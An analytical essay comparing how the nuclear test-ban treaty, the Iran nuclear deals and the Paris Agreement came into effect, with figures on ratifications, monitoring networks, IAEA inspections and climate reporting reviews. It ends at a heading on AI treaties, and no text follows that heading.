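Ratifications by states outside the required group do not affect when the treaty enters into force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify on 7 July 2026, according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (CTBTO, 2026), a release from the treaty's preparatory commission. The foreword to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the negotiations, counted nine required states still missing at the end of 2008. Indonesia's ratification in 2012 reduced the number to eight, but it returned to nine when Russia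 withdrew its ratification in November 2023. Vladimir Putin said he wanted to match the position of the United States, which had signed but not ratified. Russia remains a signatory.

RIA Novosti's *МИД оценил перспективы вступления в силу запрета на ядерные испытания* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry called the treaty's prospects of entering into force unclear and chiefly blamed the United States. Some of the other states whose ratification is still needed have tied their decisions to what their neighbours do, so one refusal can hold up several ratifications. Around 2010 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that Pakistan would sign once India did, and that Egypt and Israel had linked approval to peace in the Middle East.

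Article XIV allows the states that have ratified the treaty to meet and discuss how to speed up its entry into force. *History of the Treaty*, a page from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists 13 such conferences between 1999 and 2023, and a fourteenth took place in 2025. States at these conferences decide by consensus and cannot waive a missing ratification.

### How negotiators arrived at the list

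Formal talks began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament. Johnson followed them from Geneva, and most of this account comes from her history. Many delegations wanted entry into force to depend only on the number of ratifications. Japan suggested 30 and Australia 60. A Swedish draft proposed 40, including the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). The United States also insisted on those five.

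Britain, France, Russia and later China also wanted to bind India, Israel and Pakistan, the three nuclear-capable states outside the NPT. Other governments feared that naming the three openly would seem to recognise them as nuclear powers, so the proposals used longer lists that included them. Britain suggested every member of an enlarged Conference on Disarmament, and Russia suggested 65 states, including all those with nuclear reactors or research programmes. In March 1996 Britain floated a formula that covered only the five recognised nuclear powers and these three, which caused dismay on all sides.

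Other delegations proposed ways to bring the treaty into force even if a required state did not ratify it. The United States suggested that, after two years, the states that had ratified could meet and waive the remaining requirements, provided the five nuclear powers were among them. Mexico called this condition "multi-hostage taking". Australia suggested letting each state waive the requirements for itself, as Latin American governments had done in a 1967 treaty. Austria proposed applying the treaty provisionally before it entered into force. The United States objected that a provisional treaty would lack full legal force, so inspectors could not enter a suspected state's territory without that state's cooperation.

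On 28 May the chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, put a different list into his draft. It named the 37 states due to host a main seismic station or a radioactivity laboratory in the monitoring network. According to Dutch officials, Ramaker meant it as a placeholder that would push delegations to find something better. Instead, Russia declared the clause final, and China and Pakistan backed it. India responded on 26 June by withdrawing its stations from the network, which harmed both the monitoring system and the prospects for ratification.

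Ramaker had already proposed a compromise under which, if the listed states had not all ratified within five years, any 75 ratifications would bring the treaty into force 180 days later, unless a ratifying state asked for a conference to decide. India, Israel, Japan and the United States showed interest, but Britain, China, Pakistan and Russia rejected it. At a meeting on 26 June the British ambassador, Michael Weston, reportedly said India was "wriggling on the end of a hook", and his Indian counterpart, Arundhati Ghose, replied that India was no longer a colony. British officials at a summit in Lyon later telephoned Weston and ordered him to be more flexible, but it was too late to change the outcome.

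The final list appeared on 28 June. It named the 44 states that were taking part in the newly enlarged Conference on Disarmament and had research or power reactors, according to the IAEA's lists.

### Why India objected

India objected to the test ban on two main grounds. It said a ban would preserve the existing nuclear powers' advantage unless they also agreed to eliminate their weapons, which India wanted within ten years. It also regarded the entry-into-force clause as coercion. Ramaker put on record that the clause imposed no obligation on a state outside the treaty. He was legally right, but the clause would still make India politically answerable for the fate of a treaty it had already said it would not sign.

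On 8 August Ghose offered to accept a threshold of any 65 ratifications for entry into force and warned that India would block a text that required India's ratification. India blocked the text, and supporters took the treaty to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

Thirty years later, Russia's chief negotiator, Grigory Berdennikov, said Russia had wanted the list so that it would not be bound while the United States and its closest allies were not, according to Lenta.ru's *Посол России раскрыл причину невступления в силу договора о запрете ядерных испытаний* (2026). A clause naming only the five nuclear powers would have met most of that concern. Johnson also cites a former American official's recollection of a 1996 Russian memo proposing that the five conclude a treaty among themselves. If the recollection is correct, Russia could have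 accepted a shorter list, and Ramaker gave way to a demand that was partly a bluff.

### Building the network without the treaty

Signatories set up the preparatory commission on 19 November 1996, 56 days after the treaty opened for signature. It works in Vienna and uses the initials of the permanent organisation it is meant to become, the CTBTO. Its main task is to set up the International Monitoring System, which will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*.

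The stations use four methods. Seismic stations record shock waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The first three help locate an event and estimate its size, and radioactive traces can show that it was nuclear. A data centre in Vienna processes the results and passes them to signatories.

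The commission could build on the work of an international Group of Scientific Experts, which had spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Even so, it took about four years to certify the first facilities.

| Date | Progress of the network |
|---|---|
| 2000 | First facilities certified |
| October 2006 | About 60 per cent of the system complete |
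| 2019 | 300 of 337 facilities certified (89 per cent) |
| November 2025 | 307 of 337 facilities certified (91 per cent) |

The 2019 count comes from *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*, and the 2025 count from Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. The CTBTO (2025) also reports 292 certified stations at the end of June 2025, a figure that excludes laboratories.

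Progress has been slow since 2019, with seven more certifications in about six years. The remaining sites pose the hardest logistical and political problems. Older stations also need upkeep, which the CTBTO (2026) describes as a central focus of its work in 2025. Financial pressure now threatens the monitoring, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

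### North Korea's tests

North Korea's first test, on 9 October 2006, was small, and more than a third of the network did not yet exist. Twenty stations still detected it, including some that measured radioactivity. By early 2009 the commission had added more than 60 stations and increased the number of systems for detecting radioactive gases from 10 to 20. The network later detected North Korea's other five tests, the last in 2017, and the CTBTO shared the data with governments, according to *About the Treaty* by NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that runs part of the network.

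These detections are the nearest equivalent to a first inspection. The 2006 detection came 3,667 days after the treaty opened for signature, though stations had been operating for years by then. North Korea had not signed the treaty, but the sensors were in other countries, so they could operate without its permission. Oversight that depends on entering a site would have needed that permission.

### What has to wait for entry into force

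Once the treaty is in force, any party will be able to request an on-site inspection after a suspicious event, and at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council will have to approve it. Until the treaty enters into force, there is no council to vote, no right of entry, and no conference of parties that could formally find a state in violation, suspend its rights or refer the case to the United Nations. For now, each government studies the data and reaches its own conclusion.

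The commission can only rehearse. It held a preparatory exercise in Hungary in 2024 and scheduled a full-scale practice inspection in Namibia for 2026.

The lack of inspections matters most for very small explosions. The United States has accused China and Russia of secret low-yield tests, including a possible Chinese one in 2020. Daryl Kimball explains in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that distant sensors cannot settle the dispute because they might miss such tests. He favours voluntary checks until the treaty enters into force. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to experiments that are supposed to stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. Such visits would need only the consent of the governments involved.

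### Thirty years of test data

States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions between 1945 and 1996, or about 40 a year. Since the treaty opened for signature, there have been ten confirmed tests by the usual count: two each by India and Pakistan in 1998 and six by North Korea. None of the three had signed the treaty. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, nobody was known to have tested since 2017. That nine-year pause is the longest since testing began.

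The treaty explains only part of the decline in nuclear testing. The United States, for example, last tested in 1992, before negotiations began. China's case is better evidence of the treaty's influence. Its ambassador had said that China would stop testing once the treaty was in force, which some negotiators took to mean that it planned to continue until then. Instead, China announced a moratorium from 30 July 1996, while the text was still under discussion, and has not acknowledged a test since.

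The norm looks less secure now. In autumn 2025 Donald Trump ordered American nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, but did not make clear whether he meant explosions (Lewis and Stein, 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). Russia also threatened to resume testing, and both Russia and China denied Trump's claims that they had already done so (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Kimball said in September 2026 that the administration had taken no active steps towards explosive testing that year but was probably still exploring the option.

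### Protection for each state, or a veto

The best argument for the strict clause is that a country that stops testing may fall behind a rival that continues. Weston said that requiring only a set number of ratifications, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, would not guarantee that any country that mattered would join.

During the talks, some delegations suggested that a state could protect itself by making its own ratification conditional on a particular rival's. Pakistan could then have waited for India without holding up everyone else. The list instead gave each of the 44 states a veto over entry into force, including India, which had announced its refusal before the text was final. George Perkovich, an American specialist on South Asia, had warned in June 1996 that making entry into force depend on an unlikely Indian ratification was "self defeating".

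Of the rules proposed in the negotiations, those that named no states would have worked best, judging by the ratifications so far.

| Proposed rule | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Any 30 states (Japan) | Yes |
| Any 60 states (Australia) | Yes |
| Any 65 states (India, August 1996) | Yes |
| Any 75 states after five years (Ramaker's compromise) | Yes |
| 40 states, including the five nuclear powers (Sweden) | No |
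| All 44 listed states (final text) | No |

Ramaker's compromise could have brought the treaty into force as early as March 2002. That date assumes that the same states would have ratified, but some may have found ratifying easier because the treaty was not about to bind them. Dropping only India, Israel and Pakistan from the list of states that must ratify would not have brought the treaty into force, since China and the United States have never ratified.

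If the treaty had needed only a set number of ratifications, inspectors still could not have entered China, India, North Korea or the United States unless those states joined. Nor could the United States have requested an inspection in Russia without joining. But a fixed date for entry into force would have put pressure on governments that had not ratified, as it did on the US Senate in 1997 with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the treaty would have allowed inspections in well over a hundred countries. Requiring ratification by named states was therefore probably a mistake, but it did less harm than one might expect from thirty years of delay, because the monitoring network could be built before the treaty entered into force.

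## The Iran nuclear deal: inspection without a ratified treaty

Inspectors on the ground need the host government's permission, unlike the test ban's distant sensors, but a government can give it without ratifying anything. Iran did so twice, in agreements with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States. Both were political commitments, which are promises between governments that are not binding under international law. No state has to ratify such commitments, so they have no entry-into-force threshold.

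Under the first agreement, the Joint Plan of Action, Iran froze or reversed parts of its nuclear programme for six months while the governments negotiated a lasting settlement. That settlement was the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, usually called the Iran nuclear deal, which is 159 pages long according to the Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance*. IAEA reports confirm the main dates of both agreements.

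| Agreement | Date | Step | Days after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim deal | 24 November 2013 | Governments agree the text | 0 |
| Interim deal | 13 January 2014 | Governments ask the IAEA to monitor it | 50 |
| Interim deal | 20 January 2014 | Deal takes effect; IAEA issues its first status report | 57 |
| Interim deal | 24 January 2014 | IAEA's Board endorses the monitoring | 61 |
| Full deal | 14 July 2015 | Governments agree the text | 0 |
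| Full deal | 20 July 2015 | UN Security Council endorses it | 6 |
| Full deal | 25 August 2015 | IAEA's Board authorises the monitoring | 42 |
| Full deal | 18 October 2015 | Adoption Day: deal comes into effect | 96 |
| Full deal | 16 January 2016 | Implementation Day: sanctions relief begins | 186 |

Neither deal was signed, so these intervals start on the day the governments agreed on the text. There was no wait for a first inspection under either deal because IAEA inspectors were already working in Iran. In January 2014 they began the extra monitoring four days before the IAEA's Board endorsed it.

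These intervals leave out the negotiations. European governments had been talking to Iran about its nuclear programme since 2003, and the full deal took another 597 days after the interim one. The process took 783 days from the interim deal to Implementation Day, slightly longer than New START took from the launch of talks to its first inspection. But the interim deal was in effect for 726 of those days, so inspectors had extra access for nearly the whole period. The governments extended it to November 2014, then to June 2015, and finally "until further communication", as the IAEA (2016) recorded.

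### Verified steps in exchange for sanctions relief

Both deals broke the bargain into steps that inspectors could check. Uranium for power stations is usually up to 5 per cent uranium-235, the isotope a weapon needs in a concentration of about 90 per cent. Machines called centrifuges raise that share, a process known as enrichment. When the interim deal took effect, Iran had 209.1 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, enriched to as much as 20 per cent. It promised to dilute half within three months and to convert the rest within six months to oxide, which is harder to enrich further.

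By mid-March 2014 Iran had diluted 74.6 kilograms and fed 31.7 into the conversion process, together 51 per cent of the total, according to the IAEA's *Status of Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2014). It was behind on one promise, because the plant for converting newly enriched uranium was unfinished and that conversion had not begun. In return, Iran received $4.2 billion of its frozen funds in instalments, some of which depended on its progress with the dilution. Paying in stages limited what either side could lose if the other stopped complying.

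Under the full deal, Iran would get most of the sanctions relief only after it had made a long list of physical changes. The deal set no date for Implementation Day, which would come when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had finished. The IAEA went through the list item by item in *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, dated 16 January 2016. Iran had removed the core vessel from its unfinished reactor at Arak and filled its openings with concrete. It had cut the enrichment plant at Natanz to 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type and put the surplus machines in storage under continuous monitoring. It had also removed all nuclear material from Fordow, its underground enrichment plant.

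Governments had prepared the sanctions relief in advance so that no legislature could hold it up at the end. Under the deal's implementation schedule, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU would adopt a regulation around Adoption Day that would end sanctions only on Implementation Day. The UN Security Council (2015) had likewise decided that seven earlier resolutions on Iran would lapse as soon as it received the inspectors' report, and they lapsed the day the report arrived.

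The 90 days between the Security Council's endorsement and Adoption Day gave Iran and the United States time for domestic reviews, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix A*. In the American review, opponents in Congress had to pass a resolution to stop the deal, rather than supporters having to win a vote to approve it.

One part of the inspection regime, the Additional Protocol, did take the form of a treaty. Iran agreed to apply it provisionally from Implementation Day, and its government was not due to seek parliament's ratification until October 2023, eight years after Adoption Day. Inspectors therefore got the protocol's wider access at once, but Iran could easily end it.

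### What inspectors already had in place

The IAEA could start quickly because Iran had belonged to the NPT from the beginning and had a safeguards agreement in force since 1974. Inspectors knew the declared sites, had cameras and seals in place, and reported on Iran to the Board every quarter. An IAEA list of these sites from November 2015, reproduced by SIPRI, includes nine locations in hospitals. The interim deal mainly required more of the same work and visits to some new places.

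The IAEA's *Monitoring and Verification in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2014), a plan from three days before the interim deal took effect, describes the extra work the deal required. Inspectors would go to Natanz and Fordow every day to collect camera recordings. They would also visit centrifuge workshops and uranium mines and mills under managed access, which lets the host protect sensitive information. The agency needed more equipment and laboratory analysis. It put the extra cost at €6 million for six months and expected to cover only €0.5 million of that by moving staff and postponing other work. The rest would have to come from voluntary contributions by member states.

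Monitoring the interim deal and preparing for the full one ultimately cost €15.2 million, of which 31 countries voluntarily contributed €14.2 million. A second report of the same title, published in February 2016, put the cost of the full deal at €9.2 million a year, and the IAEA had €8.8 million in hand. That yearly cost was less than a tenth of the early estimate for the American INF inspection agency. The IAEA turned its Iran task force into a permanent office on 1 March 2016, and Iran agreed to increase the number of inspectors cleared to work there to 130–150 within nine months.

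Under the full deal, inspectors could still visit Natanz daily on request, and they gained devices that measured enrichment continuously and electronic seals that transmitted their status. The monitoring was precise enough to catch small excesses. On 17 February 2016, inspectors found that Iran had 130.9 tonnes of heavy water, a liquid used in some reactors, against a limit of 130. Iran had already set aside 20 tonnes for export, and the shipment had left by 24 February.

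Checks at the declared enrichment sites were fully operating by Implementation Day, 90 days after the deal came into effect. The IAEA began searching for undeclared sites under the Additional Protocol only then, and it never concluded that Iran had no hidden nuclear activities, a finding it calls the "broader conclusion".

An agreement in a field without an inspectorate could not match this timetable just by skipping ratification. The political deals saved months of parliamentary approval, but they relied on inspection rules, staff and site records built up over years under a ratified treaty.

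### How the deal came apart

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018, 843 days after Implementation Day, and reimposed American sanctions. The Obama administration had been open about how few legal barriers there were to withdrawal. According to Lawfare, the State Department told Mike Pompeo in 2015 that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and that nobody had signed it. Pompeo was then a congressman and had become secretary of state by the time of the withdrawal. Testimony published by FDD (2018), a Washington think tank that opposed the deal, quotes an earlier prediction that the next president would have "the legal right under both domestic and international law" to scrap it.

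Iran kept to the main limits for about a year after the withdrawal and then began to exceed them. On 23 February 2021, as a new Iranian law required, it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring measures, which had lasted 1,865 days, just over five years. Inspectors could still visit declared nuclear sites under the safeguards agreement, but they lost access to the workshops that made centrifuge parts. In 2022 they also lost the cameras they had installed under the deal. From then on the IAEA could count the centrifuges at Natanz but could not reliably tell how many Iran had built and stored elsewhere.

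The UN sanctions returned in September 2025 through snapback, a procedure in the Security Council's resolution. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August. The sanctions returned about three weeks before the resolution was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after Adoption Day. Iran, China and Russia dispute that the restored sanctions are valid.

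### Inspections in 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors into those sites since. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but nobody outside Iran has verified this stockpile for almost 18 months.

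Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites in 2025, the IAEA's director general told its Board that November (the statement is on the Iran Watch website). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that by November the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr nuclear power station. Iran had also announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan just before the 2025 war. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing started, but they have never seen it, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is.

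The United States and Iran tried another quick political agreement in 2026. Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a 14-paragraph memorandum on 17 June to end the war. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), Iran's enriched uranium would at a minimum be diluted on site under IAEA supervision, and the two sides would settle enrichment and other nuclear questions within 60 days.

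Within a week, the United States and Iran disagreed about what they had promised. Trump said that Iran had accepted inspections "long into the future", while Iranian officials said they had made no decision on access (Sim, 2026, *Trump touts Iran inspection deal as Tehran disputes terms*). Fighting resumed at the end of June. The memorandum was not extended and expired on 17 August (MercoPress, 2026, *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened*). The interim deal of 2013 was also short, but it specified which plants inspectors could enter and how often, and the governments spent seven weeks settling the details with the IAEA before it took effect.

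In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening further attacks, but affirmed a "firm commitment" to resume its safeguards obligations when conditions allowed. Iranian state media reported that the country's nuclear chief later ruled out inspections under threat as long as the agency refused to condemn the strikes (Press TV, *Iran's nuclear chief*, 2026). The IAEA says it could return at short notice.

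### Whether a treaty would have lasted longer

*Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019), a paper published by George Mason University's National Security Institute, argues that the deal failed partly because it was informal. Obama did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty, arrange in advance for Congress to approve it another way, or ask the parties to sign it. The next president could therefore leave without giving notice or asking anyone.

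But Obama could not have obtained a treaty. In September 2015, 58 of the 100 senators voted to move ahead with a resolution rejecting the deal, so a two-thirds majority for a treaty was out of reach. Ordinary legislation would have failed too, because most House members also opposed the deal. Without a political commitment, there would probably have been no deal, or a much narrower one.

Governments have abandoned ratified treaties too, though the INF Treaty lasted 31 years and New START lasted 12 before Russia suspended it. They outlasted the Iran deal partly because a treaty that wins two thirds of the Senate already has support in both parties. The legal form itself also offered some protection. The INF Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, and a similar rule in the Iran deal would have given the other governments time to negotiate before American sanctions returned.

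Iran's record is the strongest reason to doubt that ratifying the nuclear deal would have kept inspectors in the country. Iran's safeguards agreement is legally binding and remains in force, but the IAEA still cannot enter the bombed sites. The binding agreement did, however, outlast the political one by several years. After February 2021, it was the only reason inspectors could visit Natanz and Fordow, and they kept visiting until the war.

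## The Paris Agreement: quick entry into force, slow reporting

Barack Obama kept the Iran nuclear deal out of the Senate by making it a political commitment. In 2016 he also joined the Paris Agreement on climate change without a Senate vote, although that agreement is a treaty under international law and legally binding. It entered into force 196 days after opening for signature, sooner than any other treaty with more than two parties described so far. Outside experts first reviewed a country's report under the agreement seven and a half years after it entered into force.

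Each party sets its own target for limiting greenhouse gas emissions and must submit a new one every five years. Under Article 13, governments report their emissions and progress every two years, and teams of experts from other countries review the reports. These reviews are the nearest equivalent to inspections, since nobody inspects power stations or farms directly.

The adoption and signature dates below come from the Council of the EU's *The Paris Agreement*. The threshold and entry-into-force dates come from *Paris Agreement*, a page by the UNFCCC secretariat, which serves both the 1992 United Nations climate convention and the Paris Agreement.

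| Date | Step | Days after entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2015 | Governments adopt the text | −328 |
| 22 April 2016 | Agreement opens for signature | −196 |
| 3 September 2016 | United States and China join | −62 |
| 5 October 2016 | Ratifications reach the threshold | −30 |
| 4 November 2016 | Entry into force | 0 |
| December 2018 | Parties agree the main reporting rules | about 770 |
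| November 2021 | Parties agree the reporting tables | about 1,835 |
| 26 October 2023 | Andorra files the first report | 2,547 |
| 13 May 2024 | Experts start reviewing Andorra's report | 2,747 |
| 31 December 2024 | Deadline for first reports | 2,979 |

### A threshold with two parts

The agreement was to enter into force 30 days after at least 55 parties, together accounting for at least 55 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions, had joined. Its negotiators avoided the Montreal Protocol's trouble with undefined shares by fixing the figures in advance. A table in the UNFCCC record of the Paris conference lists each country's share, based on the latest data its government had submitted, which for Tuvalu were from 1994.

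The Kyoto Protocol had used the same two numbers but counted only industrialised countries' emissions.

| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 11 December 1997 | 12 December 2015 |
| Opened for signature | 16 March 1998 | 22 April 2016 |
| Entered into force | 16 February 2005 | 4 November 2016 |
| Time to entry into force | 2,529 days | 196 days |
| Emissions counted | Industrialised countries' carbon dioxide in 1990 | All countries' greenhouse gases |
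| Targets | Binding, for industrialised countries only | Chosen by each party, not binding |
| First expert reviews | 2007 | 2024 |

Under this kind of clause, each refusal makes it easier for the remaining states to block the treaty. If ratifying states must account for 55 per cent of emissions, a state needs a share of more than 45 per cent to block entry into force alone. That threshold falls by the share of each state that has already refused.

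The United States had 36.1 per cent of the emissions that counted under Kyoto, which was not enough to block the protocol alone. When George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining share needed to block it fell to 8.9 per cent, so Russia, with 17.4 per cent, could block it alone. The European Union (EU) and Japan ratified in 2002, but Russia held out for more than two years longer. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and Vladimir Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol took effect 90 days later.

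The Paris Agreement counted the whole world's emissions, which roughly halved the American share, to 17.89 per cent. If the United States had stayed out, another state would have needed more than 27 per cent to block the agreement, and China, the largest emitter, had about 20. If China had stayed out too, the share needed to block it would have fallen to about 7 per cent, just below Russia's 7.5. Russia would again have decided the date, and because it did not join until October 2019, the agreement would have taken effect at least three years later than it did.

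### The United States and China join together

Presidents Obama and Xi submitted the documents joining their countries to the Paris Agreement to the United Nations Secretary-General in Hangzhou on 3 September 2016, just before a G20 summit. The 24 states that had already joined accounted for only about 1 per cent of global emissions, and the United States and China raised the total to about 39 per cent. Because they joined together, neither country risked being bound while the other stayed out. The United States and the Soviet Union had also joined the NPT together in 1970.

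Other governments then had a reason to hurry, because only parties could take decisions at the agreement's first meeting, in Marrakesh that November. India joined on 2 October. The EU had waited for all its members before ratifying Kyoto, but this time it went ahead without some of them. According to the Council of the EU, ministers agreed on 30 September to proceed, the European Parliament consented on 4 October, and the EU deposited its ratification the next day.

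The American election on 8 November added to the pressure, since Donald Trump had promised to leave the agreement. Under Article 28, a party cannot give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement takes effect for it, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice. The agreement entered into force four days before the election, so the United States could not leave before 4 November 2020.

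Obama could join so quickly because he treated the agreement as one the president could accept alone. The United States had ratified the 1992 climate convention that October with the Senate's approval, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). The Paris Agreement was made under that convention and mostly added duties to report. However, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had said in 1992 that any later agreement with binding emission targets would need a separate Senate vote. American negotiators therefore insisted on non-binding targets. In the last hours of the Paris conference, they got "shall" changed to "should" in a sentence about rich countries' emission cuts.

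Republicans controlled the Senate, and many of them argued that Obama needed its consent to join the agreement. He would almost certainly have lost the vote. Even a friendlier Senate might have taken too long. The Senate voted on New START 258 days after it was signed, which is longer than the Paris Agreement took to go from signature to entry into force.

Joining without Senate approval also made it easier for the United States to leave and return. Trump withdrew in November 2020, Joe Biden rejoined three months later, and Trump withdrew again in January 2026, leaving 194 parties. But Senate approval might not have kept the United States in, since it also left the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved.

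### Targets that do not bind

The agreement's central clause says parties "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures, with the aim of achieving the objectives" of their targets. Fredriksson, Sharma and Wollscheid (2024), in *Legal Traditions and the Ratification of the Paris Agreement*, summarise the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky's reasons for thinking this does not oblige any one government to meet its target. A government must pursue measures with that aim, but need not carry out the measures or achieve the aim. The duty also falls on the parties collectively, and the agreement does not properly define the "objectives".

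Fredriksson and his co-authors analysed when 175 countries ratified the agreement. Among countries that had not yet ratified, those with common-law systems, such as Britain's, were 71 per cent more likely to do so at any given time than those with civil-law systems, such as France's. They attribute this to the agreement's non-binding targets, because common-law countries tend to prefer flexible international rules. The evidence is indirect because every country was considering the same text, so nobody can observe how they would have treated a binding one.

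Earlier research compared many environmental agreements and found that strict obligations made ratification less likely. A 2013 study suggested that stricter monitoring did not have this effect. If both findings are right, governments joined the Paris Agreement quickly mainly because its targets were voluntary, and tougher review rules might not have put them off.

Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* draws a similar contrast with Kyoto, whose jointly negotiated targets probably discouraged the United States and others from taking part. But it also points out that Paris's looser design lets governments promise little and rely on the efforts of others.

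### Eight years to the first deadline

Article 13 required reports and reviews but left the detailed rules for later. *The Enhanced Transparency Framework (Discussion Paper)*, by the American climate think tank C2ES, describes how governments completed them. They agreed on most of the rules at the 2018 climate conference, the reporting tables in 2021, and the last provisions, on trading emission cuts, in 2024. One set of rules covered every party, so countries did not have to negotiate separate terms as they had for nuclear safeguards.

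The 2018 decision set the deadline for first reports at the end of 2024. Governments agreed the main rules when only about a quarter of the 2,979 days between entry into force and that deadline had passed. They spent almost three more years on the reporting tables, partly because the COVID-19 pandemic delayed the 2021 conference by a year. The deadline did not move, so governments had less time to prepare. The secretariat was still changing its electronic reporting tools in December 2024, according to *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement* (Moosmann, 2025).

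Meanwhile, reporting continued under the 1992 convention. Industrialised countries filed detailed emissions inventories every year, and experts reviewed them, so the long wait caused little loss of information about those countries. The delay mattered more for developing countries, including China, whose earlier reports had been less frequent and less detailed.

### Late reports and early reviews

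By the deadline, 86 parties had filed reports. The least developed countries and small island states could report at their discretion. Moosmann found that 73 of the 120 other parties (61 per cent) filed on time. That was better than the 36 per cent of members that met the first deadline under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though governments had known the Paris deadline for six years.

In UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), developing countries gave several reasons for their difficulties with reporting. Many had only a few trained staff and relied on foreign consultants. International funding for the reports was slow to arrive. A group of small island states said the reporting tools suited larger emitters and created extra work for small teams.

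| Date | First reports filed | Expert reviews held |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 86 | 3 |
| 15 April 2025 | 101 | 15 |
| February 2026 | 129 | 50 |
| November 2026 | 140 | 112 |

The April report count comes from UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), which says those reports covered about 75 per cent of global emissions. The February count comes from Jigme (2026), in *Transparency Outlook*. The first three review counts come from a dated list by UNFCCC (2026). Both November figures come from the COP 31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that governments failed to adopt at that month's climate conference.

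Andorra filed its report 14 months early and was the first country reviewed. Six experts from Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Denmark, Estonia and South Africa spent five days there in May 2024. UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report* (2024) found that Andorra's emissions in 2021 were 14.1 per cent above its target for 2030 and that it was behind on energy audits of public buildings. It also listed gaps in the country's emissions data.

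If this review is counted as the equivalent of an inspection, the time to first inspection was therefore 2,747 days, or 7.5 years. The experts' report came out on 4 October 2024, 7.9 years after entry into force. Kyoto's first expert reviews, which covered only industrialised countries, came about two years after it took effect. Counting from the day each treaty opened for signature, the first review took about nine years under Kyoto and eight under Paris, so the Paris Agreement had lost most of its early lead by its first review.

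Andorra's emissions are tiny, and experts reviewed the large emitters later. They reviewed the EU's report in February 2025 and China's that September, almost nine years after entry into force. By 19 May 2026 they had reviewed 82 parties and visited 65 of them. They examined most of the others from Bonn, including China, Brazil and Indonesia. The United States, India and Russia were not among the 82, and the United States had already left the agreement. Coverage is therefore still incomplete after ten years.

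### What the reviews can do

Under the treaty text published by the UK Government, the system must be "non-intrusive, non-punitive". Experts can say whether a country's figures follow the rules and whether it is on course to meet its target, but they cannot rule that the target is too weak.

After the expert review, governments question one another in public. Andorra, Guyana and Panama went first, in June 2025. In UNFCCC's *New Era of Climate Transparency Begins at June Climate Meetings*, Simon Stiell, the UN climate chief, described the session as "a dialogue, not a review". The Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework* calls the first round of reporting a solid start but finds that governments and campaigners paid far less attention to the public questioning than its designers had expected.

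That is a serious weakness, because voluntary targets depend on outside pressure. In *Is Enhanced Transparency the "Backbone" of the Paris Agreement?*, van Deursen and Gupta question the common assumption that compulsory reporting can make up for letting governments choose their own targets. Even a prompt and accurate review will change little if nobody uses it to press a government to do more.

### Whether the delay was worth it

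Leaving the review rules for later was probably the right choice in 2015. If negotiators had finished them first and taken the same three years, the text would have been ready in December 2018, when Trump was president. The United States would almost certainly have stayed out, and China might have hesitated to join without it.

The six years between the main rules and the first deadline are harder to justify. Industrialised countries already compiled most of the data every year and could probably have reported by the end of 2022, a year after the tables were ready. But an earlier deadline for them would have partly restored Kyoto's division between rich and poor countries, which American negotiators in particular had gone to Paris to end.

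## The first AI treaties: the Council of Europe convention and the World AI Cooperation Organization

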